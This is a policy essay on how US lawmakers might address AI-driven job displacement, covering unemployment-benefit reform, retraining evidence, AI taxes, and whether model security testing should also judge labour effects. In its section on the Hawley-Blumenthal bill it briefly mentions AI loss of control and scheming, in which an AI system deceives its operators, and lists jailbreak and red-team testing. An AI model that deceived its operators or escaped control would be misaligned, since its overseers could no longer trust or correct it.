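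Several witnesses at the July hearing thought this kind of help mattered more than preparing for mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs the Indianapolis workforce group EmployIndy, most feared that AI would break the career paths through which people gain experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring by skill, warned that a company automating the demanding parts of junior jobs might lose its future managers. A training course only partly solves this problem. It can teach a graduate to review a contract, but the graduate still needs a firm willing to pay a beginner to do it.

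### Extending unemployment benefits

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the most detailed income-support proposal on October 23, 2026. His draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set federal minimums for the amount and duration of benefits, which now vary widely among the states. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly payment would have to be at least 75 per cent of a worker's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum. That maximum could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

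For example, a worker who earned $15,600 in the best quarter made $1,200 a week, and 75 per cent of that is $900. If the state's average weekly wage was also $1,200, the state could cap the worker's payment at $800. Because of the cap, the 75 per cent rule matters most to people on low and middling wages. A displaced software engineer on $3,000 a week would still face a large drop in income.

Under the proposed bill, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer in a bad downturn. They could run for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). An earlier version of the proposal also added weeks automatically. According to a 2025 summary from Senator Bennet's office, Congress had to create emergency programmes in March 2020, and these did nothing to fix the underlying system. An automatic trigger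 would provide help without waiting for Congress to agree that there was a crisis.

The trigger also deals with part of the attribution problem, because it depends on how many people are out of work and not on why. But 8.5 per cent is a high threshold, which national unemployment has reached this century only after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise from 4.5 to 8.5 per cent would mean nearly seven million more unemployed people. AI could eliminate most of the jobs in several occupations without putting close to that many people out of work.

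The draft has a separate programme for these workers, Transition Wages, which would support them while they retrain. Blake says the support would last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a report of income support lasting up to two years. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes the programme as help for workers "displaced by AI disruption", which brings back the problem of attribution. If eligibility depends on the cause of the job loss, a claims officer may have to decide whether a dismissed bookkeeper lost the job because of software or a recession. The bookkeeper could then lose the benefit if the employer denies using AI to replace staff.

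The simplest way to avoid this is to help anyone who loses a job. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose work "for any reason". This approach costs more because it also covers people whose job losses have nothing to do with AI. However, it is hard to see why a worker displaced by a chatbot deserves more help than one whose factory burned down, and officials would not have to determine whether AI caused a job loss, which even economists find difficult. Much of Wyden's draft is already general, including a proposed jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover.

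Unemployment insurance already operates in every state, so it should be easier to expand than a training pilot, but states may need time to change how they calculate benefits. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits partly because many state computer systems could not quickly calculate a percentage of each claimant's old wage. Wyden's draft would require such a calculation and gives states until January 2028 to make the change. If many workers were displaced before then, the new formula might not be ready.

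Another worry is that longer benefits lead some people to put off taking a job. This is less of a concern at 8.5 per cent unemployment than when jobs are plentiful, because when jobs are scarce, a person who takes one often takes it from another applicant. A more serious limitation is that unemployment insurance supports people until they find similar work, and after a large technological change there may be little of it. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would also require other responses.

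### What happened when the government tried this before

The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave retraining and extended income support to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The Labor Department investigated the petition from each group of workers and decided whether trade had caused their job losses. Congress let the programme lapse for new groups in July 2022.

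In an official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program Under the 2002 Amendments*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) matched participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits and followed both groups for four years. Participants spent much of the early period in training, when they earned less. In the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group.

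By contrast, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found that workers whose petitions were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years than otherwise similar workers whose petitions were denied, though their annual advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. The study used Census data on about 300,000 people. The comparison was possible because some Labor Department investigators approved more petitions than others, and groups were assigned to investigators almost at random.

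Hyman's design is more convincing. People who enter a long retraining programme may have worse prospects than those who do not, and matching on age, industry and past wages cannot fully correct for that. The ten-year window also allows time for the benefits of training to appear. But the result applies most directly to borderline cases, where a different investigator might have decided differently. It also comes from a period when laid-off factory workers could retrain for occupations that were still growing. If AI changes many occupations at once, it will be harder to choose what to train people for.

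Broader training programmes also have a mixed record. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, ran a randomised trial of the main federal programmes for jobseekers in 28 local areas. Some people could receive funding for training, while others could get only help such as job-search advice and one-to-one counselling. Access to the funding did not raise earnings over the 30 months after enrolment, but access to the one-to-one help did. Many people without the funding found training elsewhere, which partly explains the result for training. The trial therefore tested the value of an extra offer of training more than the value of training itself.

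Training tied to particular industries has done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in fields such as health care and information technology, and found lasting earnings gains of more than 10 per cent. The programmes screened applicants carefully and worked closely with employers, which probably helps to explain the results but also makes it difficult to expand such a programme to a million people in a year. Information technology is also one of the fields in which AI is now changing entry-level work.

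Overall, the evidence supports funding retraining, but not relying on it as the main response to a sudden shock. The programmes with the best results were selective and took years to build, which lends considerable support to GovAI's doubt about scale. This is a reason to put more weight on benefits, which can at least pay people while they look for other work.

### Taxing AI to pay for the help

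Displacement would reduce tax revenue just as more people needed support. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that US law taxes capital more lightly. If income moved from wages to profits, the economy could grow while the government collected less.

Ramzanali sorts the possible taxes by who would pay them. Some would fall on AI companies and their business customers, such as a tax on revenue, windfall profits or tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and produces. Others would fall on employers, such as a tax on layoffs or a surcharge for displaced workers. A tax on AI companies can raise money from AI whether or not it displaces anyone, while a layoff tax makes layoffs more expensive whatever the reason for them. The United States already has a mild version of a layoff tax, because employers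 whose former staff claim more unemployment benefits generally pay higher payroll tax.

Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on September 24, 2026, would tax the largest technology companies. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three new taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI use as measured by the data it generates, and AI firms' "excess profits". The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, overseen by a council that includes experts from labour and higher education. The fund would pay for grants, small-business programmes and higher unemployment benefits, which would replace at least 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks. Congress would provide an initial $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time.

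The $30 billion in start-up money matters because layoffs may come before the tax receipts, but it would not last long in a serious crisis. A benefit of $900 a week for 26 weeks costs $23,400, so $30 billion would pay for about 1.3 million such claims if the fund bore the whole cost and spent nothing on its other programmes. After that, the fund would depend on the taxes, and Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much it expected them to raise.

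The taxes are also only loosely connected to displacement. The tax writer Leahey (2026) quotes a column noting that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes holds well over a thousand words of plain text, while a two-megabyte picture would count as 200 units. If every unit carried the same tax, a picture for a birthday card would be taxed far more than a legal memo that had replaced a day of somebody's work. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make a profit, so for now the profits tax might collect little from the companies whose models people worry about most. The advertising tax should bring in money sooner, but a company can sell many advertisements without displacing anyone.

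A tax meant only to raise revenue for benefits need not track harm. Income tax, for example, pays for fire brigades but isn't based on who causes fires. Several of the bill's supporters, however, want AI companies to pay for the damage they do. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, argued in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, that the companies "ushering in AI should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause". For that, the government would need to know how much harm each company had done, which nobody can measure yet.

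Other proposals differ in the size and timing of the tax. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill in June for a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The government would receive a 50 per cent stake in each company and spend the returns on public dividends, education, health care and housing. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another bill, which would spend the proceeds of a token tax on housing construction, infrastructure and care work if AI caused mass unemployment. Wyden would put an excise tax on data-centre operators to fund help for workers. His tax and his unemployment reforms are in separate drafts, so Congress could pass the benefits and fund them another way.

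### Which tools would gain from early warning

None of these tools requires access to an unreleased model. Layoff notices depend on decisions employers have already made, longer unemployment benefits depend on the unemployment rate, and the proposed taxes depend on sales, profits or use.

Some of the proposed tools could work better with advance notice of what models will be able to do. Survey designers could add questions about an occupation before AI changes it. Colleges and grant-makers could avoid expanding courses in skills that the next models are likely to have. The benchmarks of automatable tasks in Banks's bill come closest to a model test, and the Labor Department could in principle run them on a model before its release.

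Running employment benchmarks during the pre-release review would probably bring little gain. A review under Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days, and a college needs far longer to design a course, hire teachers and train its first students. Employers also take time to reorganise their work around a new model. If the Labor Department ran the same benchmarks on the day of a public release, it would lose only a few weeks, and it could publish the results without the secrecy that surrounds the cyber reviews. Information about what developers expect their models to do in two or three years would be more useful for planning training, but no test of a finished model can measure that directly.

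## The case for separate instruments

Supporters of separate instruments think a cyber test and an unemployment benefit should have almost nothing in common. The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, states the view briefly in *Regulating AI* (Furman, 2025): "Not every problem caused by AI can be solved by regulating AI." Furman would address effects on jobs through training, wage subsidies and a more progressive system of taxes and benefits. He would leave the risks of AI products to agencies that already oversee particular fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. The essay does not discuss weapons or cyberattacks, so it supports handling effects on jobs outside AI regulation more than it supports any particular security test.

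### Different harms, different remedies

Suppose a translation agency employs ten translators at $60,000 a year each. It buys an AI system for $100,000 a year and keeps four of the translators, which saves it $260,000 a year. If the other six find new jobs at $40,000, they lose $120,000 a year in total. The gain is larger than the loss, so a government could tax part of the gain, compensate the six translators in full and still leave the agency or its customers better off.

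Compensation would not work when a criminal uses a model to lock a hospital's records. The ransom is usually a small part of the harm to the hospital and its patients, who never agreed to take the risk, and money cannot compensate a patient who dies. It therefore makes sense to prevent attacks by withholding a dangerous model, securing its weights or giving defenders time to patch their software. When AI displaces workers, it makes more sense to let the change happen and share the costs through insurance and retraining.

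National-security and labour-market harms can both be permanent. Nobody can recall a released pathogen or stolen model weights, and a translator who loses a job at 58 may never earn $60,000 again. The difference is that money can make up for much of the translator's loss.

The arithmetic also depends on the six translators finding other work. If none of them did, they would lose $360,000 a year, more than the agency saved. The agency would still buy the system, because it would not bear their loss. The argument for letting markets adjust therefore weakens as other jobs become harder to find, and is weakest in the mass unemployment that people fear most.

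### Who decides, and when

Employers decide how to use a model once its developer has released it. Two insurers might buy the same system, and one might lay off half its claims staff while the other keeps its staff and settles claims twice as fast. An essay published by Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes displacement as the result of "opaque executive decisions". If those decisions cause the harm, a rule that binds only developers does not cover the employers who make them.

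The government has reason to test developers' models for cyberattack risks, even though criminals carry out the attacks, because a developer can train a model to refuse to write an exploit. A developer has no comparable way to refuse requests that will lead to somebody losing a job. An accountant working faster and a manager preparing to do without the accountant may type exactly the same question. Employers are also much easier to regulate than criminals. They are registered, pay payroll tax and already have to report mass layoffs, so the government can deal with them directly.

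The two effects also differ in timing. A model can help an attacker on the day of its release, so it has to be tested before then. Effects on jobs build up over months or years, as firms buy software, reorganise and stop replacing people who leave. Even then they are hard to interpret. In October, Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* that experts thought the jobs picture had turned out far better than forecast, even in industries that seemed vulnerable to AI. A month later, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the effects might be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Both reports could be right. Unlike a decision about a release, a policy that responds to job losses as they appear can wait for better data.

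### Secrecy and publicity

A cyber benchmark has to stay largely secret, whereas employment statistics are useful only if they are public. Students use them to choose courses, states use them to plan budgets, and researchers use them to check the government's conclusions.

People who favour separation can point to the White House's unpublished testing framework. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. Protect Democracy has sued to enforce a request for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). If officials put security and labour-market findings into one review, they might apply the stricter secrecy rules for security to all of it. A college deciding whether to expand its accounting course could then struggle to find out what the government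 expects to happen to accountants.

Regulating AI's security effects requires more secrecy than regulating its labour-market effects, which is a good reason for separate data rules but a weaker one for separate laws. Statistical agencies already collect confidential data from companies and publish totals that do not identify anyone. Not all security work needs the same secrecy, either. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan wants AI safety work to take place "out in the open" in the Commerce Department, not inside the national-security agencies.

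### The principle of targeting

Economists have a more general argument for matching each tool to its problem. It comes from a 1963 article by Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami, which responded to Everett Hagen's case for tariffs. Hagen had considered a country in which factories had to pay more than farms for the same labour, although nothing about the work justified the gap. The factories would hire too few people, and Hagen concluded that a tariff on imported manufactures would help. Bhagwati and Ramaswami agreed that factories would hire too few people, but found a better remedy than a tariff.

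Suppose a shirt costs $10 to import and $12 to make at home, and the wage gap accounts for the extra $2. A $2 tariff lets the home factory compete, but every buyer pays $12, and a person willing to pay only $11 goes without. A wage subsidy of $2 a shirt helps the factory just as much and keeps the price at $10. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* sums up the lesson as fixing the problem at its source.

In *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati, 1969), the condition for the best outcome is

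DRT = FRT = DRS.

For any two goods, DRT is the rate at which home producers can switch from making one to making the other, FRT is the rate at which the country can exchange them through foreign trade, and DRS is the rate at which consumers are willing to swap them. The wage gap makes DRT differ from the other two. A tariff can bring DRT back to FRT, but it also changes the prices consumers pay, which moves DRS away from FRT. The subsidy brings DRT back to FRT without changing consumer prices.

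The 1969 paper also covers goals that a government pursues for reasons other than efficiency. Security is one such goal, and keeping people in work may be another. If a government wants more defence production, subsidising that production is the cheapest way to get it. If it wants more people to work in a certain activity, it should subsidise their employment there.

A release condition based on jobs would resemble the tariff. If regulators held back a coding model to protect junior programmers, they would also keep it from hospitals that needed to fix their software and from programmers it would make more productive. A wage subsidy would help junior programmers without restricting the model's other uses.

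Bhagwati also considers mass unemployment, the case in which the translators find no work. *Free Trade Today* (Bhagwati, 2001) recounts how John Maynard Keynes came to support tariffs around 1930 because they would shift spending towards goods made at home. Bhagwati agrees that free trade alone may be a poor policy in a slump, but argues that the better response is to increase total spending and keep trade free. For AI, this would mean stimulus spending or wage subsidies while the model stays on sale. This response assumes that firms with more customers hire more people. If AI could do most of the additional work, they might buy more AI instead.

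The principle also leaves open what the source of displacement is. If the source is employers' decisions and thin insurance, the right tools are those for employers and benefit claimants. But someone who thinks the source is developers' preference for systems that replace people over systems that assist them could use the same principle to justify a rule for developers. Funding is another difficulty, because a tariff brings in revenue and a subsidy uses it. A legislature that refuses to pay for the better tool may have to choose between a worse one and nothing.

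The targeting principle also does not show that separate agencies should hold the instruments. Bhagwati connects it with the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that a government generally needs as many instruments as it has targets. Bhagwati and other trade economists also wanted to leave labour standards to the International Labour Organization (ILO) and keep them out of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Reddy (2009), in *The World Trading System*, replies that Tinbergen knew that different instruments might need coordination. Whether separate institutions should control them is a practical question that the rule does not settle. Reddy is right, and the same applies to AI, where the principle supports separate instruments but a case for separate agencies needs further arguments.

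### How a jobs test could protect incumbents

Furman fears that central licensing of AI would come to protect established businesses, as other well-intentioned rules have. He cites medieval guilds and certificate-of-need laws. Under these laws, a company in many American states must obtain a certificate showing that an area needs a new hospital before building one, and existing hospitals can use the process to keep out a competitor.

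A jobs test would be especially easy to misuse in this way. Most software cannot attack a power grid, so a cyber test catches only a few models. But nearly every useful business tool saves labour, and a rival, a trade association or a union could truthfully say so about almost any model it wanted to stop. Officials would then have to decide which savings were acceptable. Furman thinks it "virtually impossible" for regulators to predict whether each advance will replace jobs or increase inequality. When officials cannot predict the effect, lobbying is more likely to determine the result.

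When the Clinton administration wanted the WTO to take up labour standards, Bhagwati made a similar complaint in *Don't Muddy the Waters* (Bhagwati, 1999), writing that mixing moral concerns with trade would make those concerns "captive to protectionism". His evidence was that the proposed clause covered child labour, for which poor countries would be accused, but not enforcement against sweatshops in the United States. A jobs test might be selective in the same way. Lawyers have well-organised professional bodies and call-centre workers mostly do not, so a model that drafts contracts might meet more resistance than one that answers telephones, even if the second displaced far more people.

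The government could misuse the test as well. A president who controlled releases could delay a model that threatened jobs in a state with a close election, or let a friendly company go first. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Such an arrangement would matter more if the centre's findings covered the whole economy as well as a short list of dangerous capabilities.

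Security tests have this problem too. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the government's testing rules, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A month of negotiations with intelligence officials is also easier for a large company than for a start-up. But with a security test, the government accepts some risk of favouritism in order to prevent disasters that it cannot undo afterwards. The objection to a jobs test is that the government would accept a larger risk even though it has other ways to help the people affected.

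### Both instruments, or only one

People who agree that model testing should not cover jobs disagree about how much else to do for workers. Some want strong tools for each effect, and Senator Josh Hawley has sponsored a separate bill for each. The bill with Mark Warner would require quarterly reports on jobs, and the one with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. According to Roll Call, Hawley was glad that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it". On the labour side, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) accepts that nobody knows how fast workers will be displaced but calls this "no excuse for failing to enact policies that can assist workers today".

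Much of the Trump administration wants a narrow security instrument and little new regulation of employment. The clearest official statement of this position is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 list of recommendations to Congress. It recommends that national-security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the concerns they raise. For workers, it recommends using "non-regulatory methods" to add AI training to existing programmes, and more study of how AI is changing the tasks within jobs. It opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI.

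The document also recommends barring states from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. Since an employer may lawfully reorganise an office and lay people off, this might prevent a state from placing special limits on layoffs that involve AI, although the document does not mention layoffs.

Supporters of light regulation often cite competition with China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put America's lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But these arguments apply to compulsory security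 tests as much as to labour rules. They are also hard to reconcile with the administration's conduct since June, which Conner describes as a "de facto" licensing system.

Free-market economists offer a reason that applies only to labour. In a discussion published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, John Cochrane calls job loss "the non-economist's first worry about any new technology" and recalls that people found other work after the printing press, the steam engine and the tractor. *New Technology, Same Anxieties*, which introduces a paper for the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, argues that existing regulations already make it harder for workers to find new opportunities. It proposes removing some of them, which would help workers whether or not AI was why they needed new work.

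Cochrane's history gives good reason to doubt that AI will leave most people permanently without work. It is less reassuring for people who lose their jobs, because new jobs may come years later, in other places, and go to other people. The R Street essay itself finds fewer entry-level openings in a few highly exposed occupations. Furman, who firmly opposes job tests, was more worried by November. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he wrote of difficult issues in "certain pockets of the labor market" and warned against "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs".

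The administration is not united either. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) relays a New York Times report that officials were privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy while Trump publicly called the safety concerns a hoax. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reported in June that policymakers were considering government stakes in AI companies, which would be a much larger intervention than anything in the March recommendations.

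The case for separate instruments is therefore not enough to justify doing little for workers. A model test cannot help a laid-off translator, but the translator may still need help. The argument for letting the translation agency buy its system relied on the possibility of compensating the people who lost. If nobody compensates them, the agency and its customers gain at the translators' expense.

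### What separation may leave out

When two measures are legally separate, lawmakers can drop one and keep the other, as happened in US trade policy. For decades, economists defended freer trade on the ground that the winners could compensate the losers, and Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to provide some of that compensation. Congress let the programme lapse for new groups in 2022, while the trade agreements stayed in force.

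The federal government already has a working security test for AI, while most measures to help workers are still bills. Greater public concern about security does not explain this gap. Brookings, a think tank, reports that people surveyed have often worried more about jobs than about product safety and national security, and that about three-quarters of adults fear job losses from AI.

Supporters of separation can reply that putting both effects in one document has not protected workers either. Biden's order covered both and placed no new duties on employers. They can add that security rules are hard enough to pass alone. In mid-September, Roll Call found no AI safety bill with enough support to move forward. These replies are fair, but they show only that combining the two does not guarantee success. Supporters who also care about workers still have to explain how a second instrument, for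 labour, will become law. Bhagwati could tell trade negotiators that "a second stone is handy" because the ILO already existed. American workers have unemployment insurance, but many of the additions that would prepare it for AI are not yet law.

Another objection is that some effects belong to neither category. A fraudster might use AI to imitate a grandson's voice and persuade a pensioner to transfer her savings. A benchmark of hacking skill would not measure how convincing the voice was, and the Labor Department would have no reason to be involved. In Section 4 of Order 14409, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or to further other crimes while doing so. A telephone scam without a break-in falls outside that priority, though it is still illegal under fraud laws. In its March recommendations, the White House asked Congress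 to strengthen enforcement against AI impersonation scams aimed at older people.

Fraud is a weak reason to merge security and employment rules, because a body that covered both would not necessarily cover fraud. Fraud needs its own instrument, and existing agencies can provide much of it. The Federal Trade Commission already pursues consumer fraud. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the commission's chairman and Jay Clayton jointly head the new Super Intelligence Force.

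Sudden mass layoffs are a harder case. Suppose a new model lets several large banks and insurers close their call centres within three months, and 200,000 people lose their jobs. A cyber test would have given no warning. Employers would generally have to file WARN notices, but no single notice would show the total job losses. In a labour force of 170 million, those losses would raise the unemployment rate by only about 0.12 percentage points, far too little to trigger the longer benefits in Senator Wyden's draft. Yet a town with three of the call centres could be in serious trouble, and if this happened in ten occupations at once, missed mortgage payments might begin to threaten the banks.

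Separate instruments could cover much of this if Congress designed the labour tools for speed. Benefits could last longer when claims rise quickly in one area or occupation, even if the national unemployment rate isn't high. GovAI similarly recommends policies that can expand as AI's effects grow, and planning for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labour market. Officials who test models could also tell the Labor Department when they see a large jump in ability, without having to forecast its effect on employment. But if layoffs came faster than the states could pay benefits, these measures would not be enough, and the government would have to consider slowing the adoption of AI.

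## The case for a single regime covering both effects

Supporters of a combined regime want officials to consider a model's security risks and its effect on jobs together, before employers can buy it. The closest proposal in Congress is the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938 (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senator Hawley has a separate bill on jobs data, but S. 2938 also lists harm to labour markets among the dangers the Energy Department would have to study. In the announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Blumenthal said a federal body would be "scrutinizing these AI models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties".

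### What S. 2938 would require

The bill covers AI systems whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to set up a testing programme, and developers would have to take part. On request, they would hand over whatever the programme needed, possibly including a model's code, training data and weights. The programme would offer classified tests by red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and report any risks it found to developers. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

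Under the bill, a developer that had not complied could not deploy its model. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the bill covers the open models that the White House framework leaves out. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

S. 2938 requires developers to take part in testing before they release a model, but it sets no score that the model must reach and includes no step at which the Secretary decides whether the release may go ahead. A developer could receive a report that its model makes biological weapons much easier to build and still be allowed to release it the next day. Some coverage made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's headline was *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would submit their models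 for "testing and approval".

The difference between taking part and getting permission might be smaller in practice. The bill does not define "participate" or give the department a deadline for finishing its tests. Officials could argue that a developer has not participated until testing is over, and could then hold a model back by testing it slowly. The bill would not itself create a licence, but it would give the Secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing.

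Some critics object even to compulsory participation. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put essentially the same programme into a much larger draft bill. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours voluntary testing, objects that the programme would duplicate CAISI's work without any new money and warns that collecting model weights would give foreign spies another target. Attackers broke into the Energy Department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons.

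This is a serious objection to handing over weights, and the labour side of the bill does not answer it. An official can use an ordinary account to test how well a model does office work, without having its weights.

### The clause on labour markets

S. 2938 is a combined regime mainly because of its definition of an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which an AI system deceives its operators. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The programme must collect data on how likely such incidents are for each model.

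The bill describes seven kinds of behaviour that count as loss of control and defines scheming, but it does not define a healthy labour market or specify how much erosion is significant. Suppose a model eliminates 50,000 bookkeeping jobs in a year while total employment rises. One official might call that a significant erosion, while another might disagree because American employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month.

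The wording causes other problems. Read literally, "and" requires an incident to erode civil liberties, competition and labour markets together. The sponsors almost certainly meant "or", but a developer's lawyer could argue for the literal reading. The word "incident" also suits a break-in better than job displacement, which can take years.

Labour comes up again in the plan for permanent oversight, which must assess whether AI could "threaten economic competition (including in labor markets)". Competition in a labour market usually means employers competing for workers. Several hospitals might weaken it by using the same software to hold down nurses' pay. That would be a harm, but it is not displacement. A model could put thousands of people out of work without reducing competition among the remaining employers.

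The bill also gives no method for testing labour effects. It calls for jailbreaking attempts, red teams and blind evaluations, which are meant to find behaviour that a developer did not intend or tried to prevent. But a company can replace its bookkeepers with AI that works as its developer intended. The bill does not mention employment surveys or forecasts, and it gives the Labor Department no role. It defines an adverse incident but does not require anyone to report one after release, so officials would not learn through the programme whether their guesses about jobs had been right.

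The public might not learn anything either. Blumenthal said the programme would inform the public, but the bill requires reports only to developers and Congress.

The release condition has a gap that matters for jobs as well. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis supporting the bill, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risk that AI will cause human extinction, regrets that the bill does not require disclosure before companies use models internally. MIRI is worried about superintelligence, but a developer could also use its best model internally to prepare tax returns for sale, displacing accountants without "deploying" the model as the bill defines the term.

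Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial summary from a site that tracks bills, takes the labour clause to mean that officials must evaluate these harms. That is a fair reading, but the clause would achieve little more. A developer could comply in full without anyone having produced a usable estimate of its model's effect on jobs.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal had a year to improve the labour clause but seem to have left it unchanged. When they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) linked to the bill as introduced in 2025. Blumenthal urged senators to support the bill at a hearing on September 30, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes the clause in its original words.

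The argument for the bill had changed more than its text. In 2025 both sponsors named labour among their reasons, though a memo described in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* gave only loss of control and weaponisation as examples of adverse incidents. In the passages of their 2026 letter that Solender quotes, the sponsors wrote about swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites and the danger to "our cyber infrastructure". This focus was natural after the summer's hacking incidents, and a short letter need not cover a whole bill. Still, if Congress passed the bill because of the 2026 letter, the Energy Department would have good reason to treat hacking as its main job.

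### The same companies and the same abilities

A better combined regime might work even though one bill has weaknesses. The most natural argument for combining them is that both effects have the same source. The same AI programming skill can help an attacker or replace a junior programmer, and a handful of companies build the most capable models. S. 2938 links its list of risks to AI's progress "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains".

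Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also linked the two effects when the bill came out. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* (MacKenzie), he reasoned that if AI can surpass human intelligence, Congress needs oversight that protects "our national security, our families, and our workforce". On this view, two agencies negotiating separately for access to the same model would waste effort, and each might miss something the other had noticed.

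But regulators often divide responsibility for a single product. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates a car's exhaust and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates how well it protects people in a crash. Both deal with the same few manufacturers, and a heavier car may protect its occupants better but emit more. The agencies need to talk to each other, but they also need different tests, because a crash test doesn't reveal much about exhaust.

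The abilities that matter for security and for jobs also overlap less than the programming example suggests. A call centre may be able to replace most of its staff with a cheap model trained on far fewer than 10^26 operations. A model that helps design a pathogen might need to be very capable, yet never replace a biologist, because much of a biologist's work happens at a laboratory bench. A threshold chosen to catch dangerous models would therefore miss some models that displace workers, and lowering it would bring many harmless models into classified testing.

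The fact that both effects come from the same models is a better argument for shared access to those models than for a single regime. If one department already has an unreleased model in a secure laboratory, it could let officials from another department use it there. That would save time and reduce the number of places from which someone could steal the model, without requiring a single test or body to judge both effects.

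### Bargaining power before release

Some supporters care less about what a test would reveal than about the power it would give the government. Hawley (2026) writes in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that "Tech companies won't change unless the law forces them to change." The sentence comes from a passage on children and chatbots, but Hawley sees the disputes over jobs, data centres and safety as parts of one struggle over "who gets to set the rules". MIRI welcomes S. 2938 partly as a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary".

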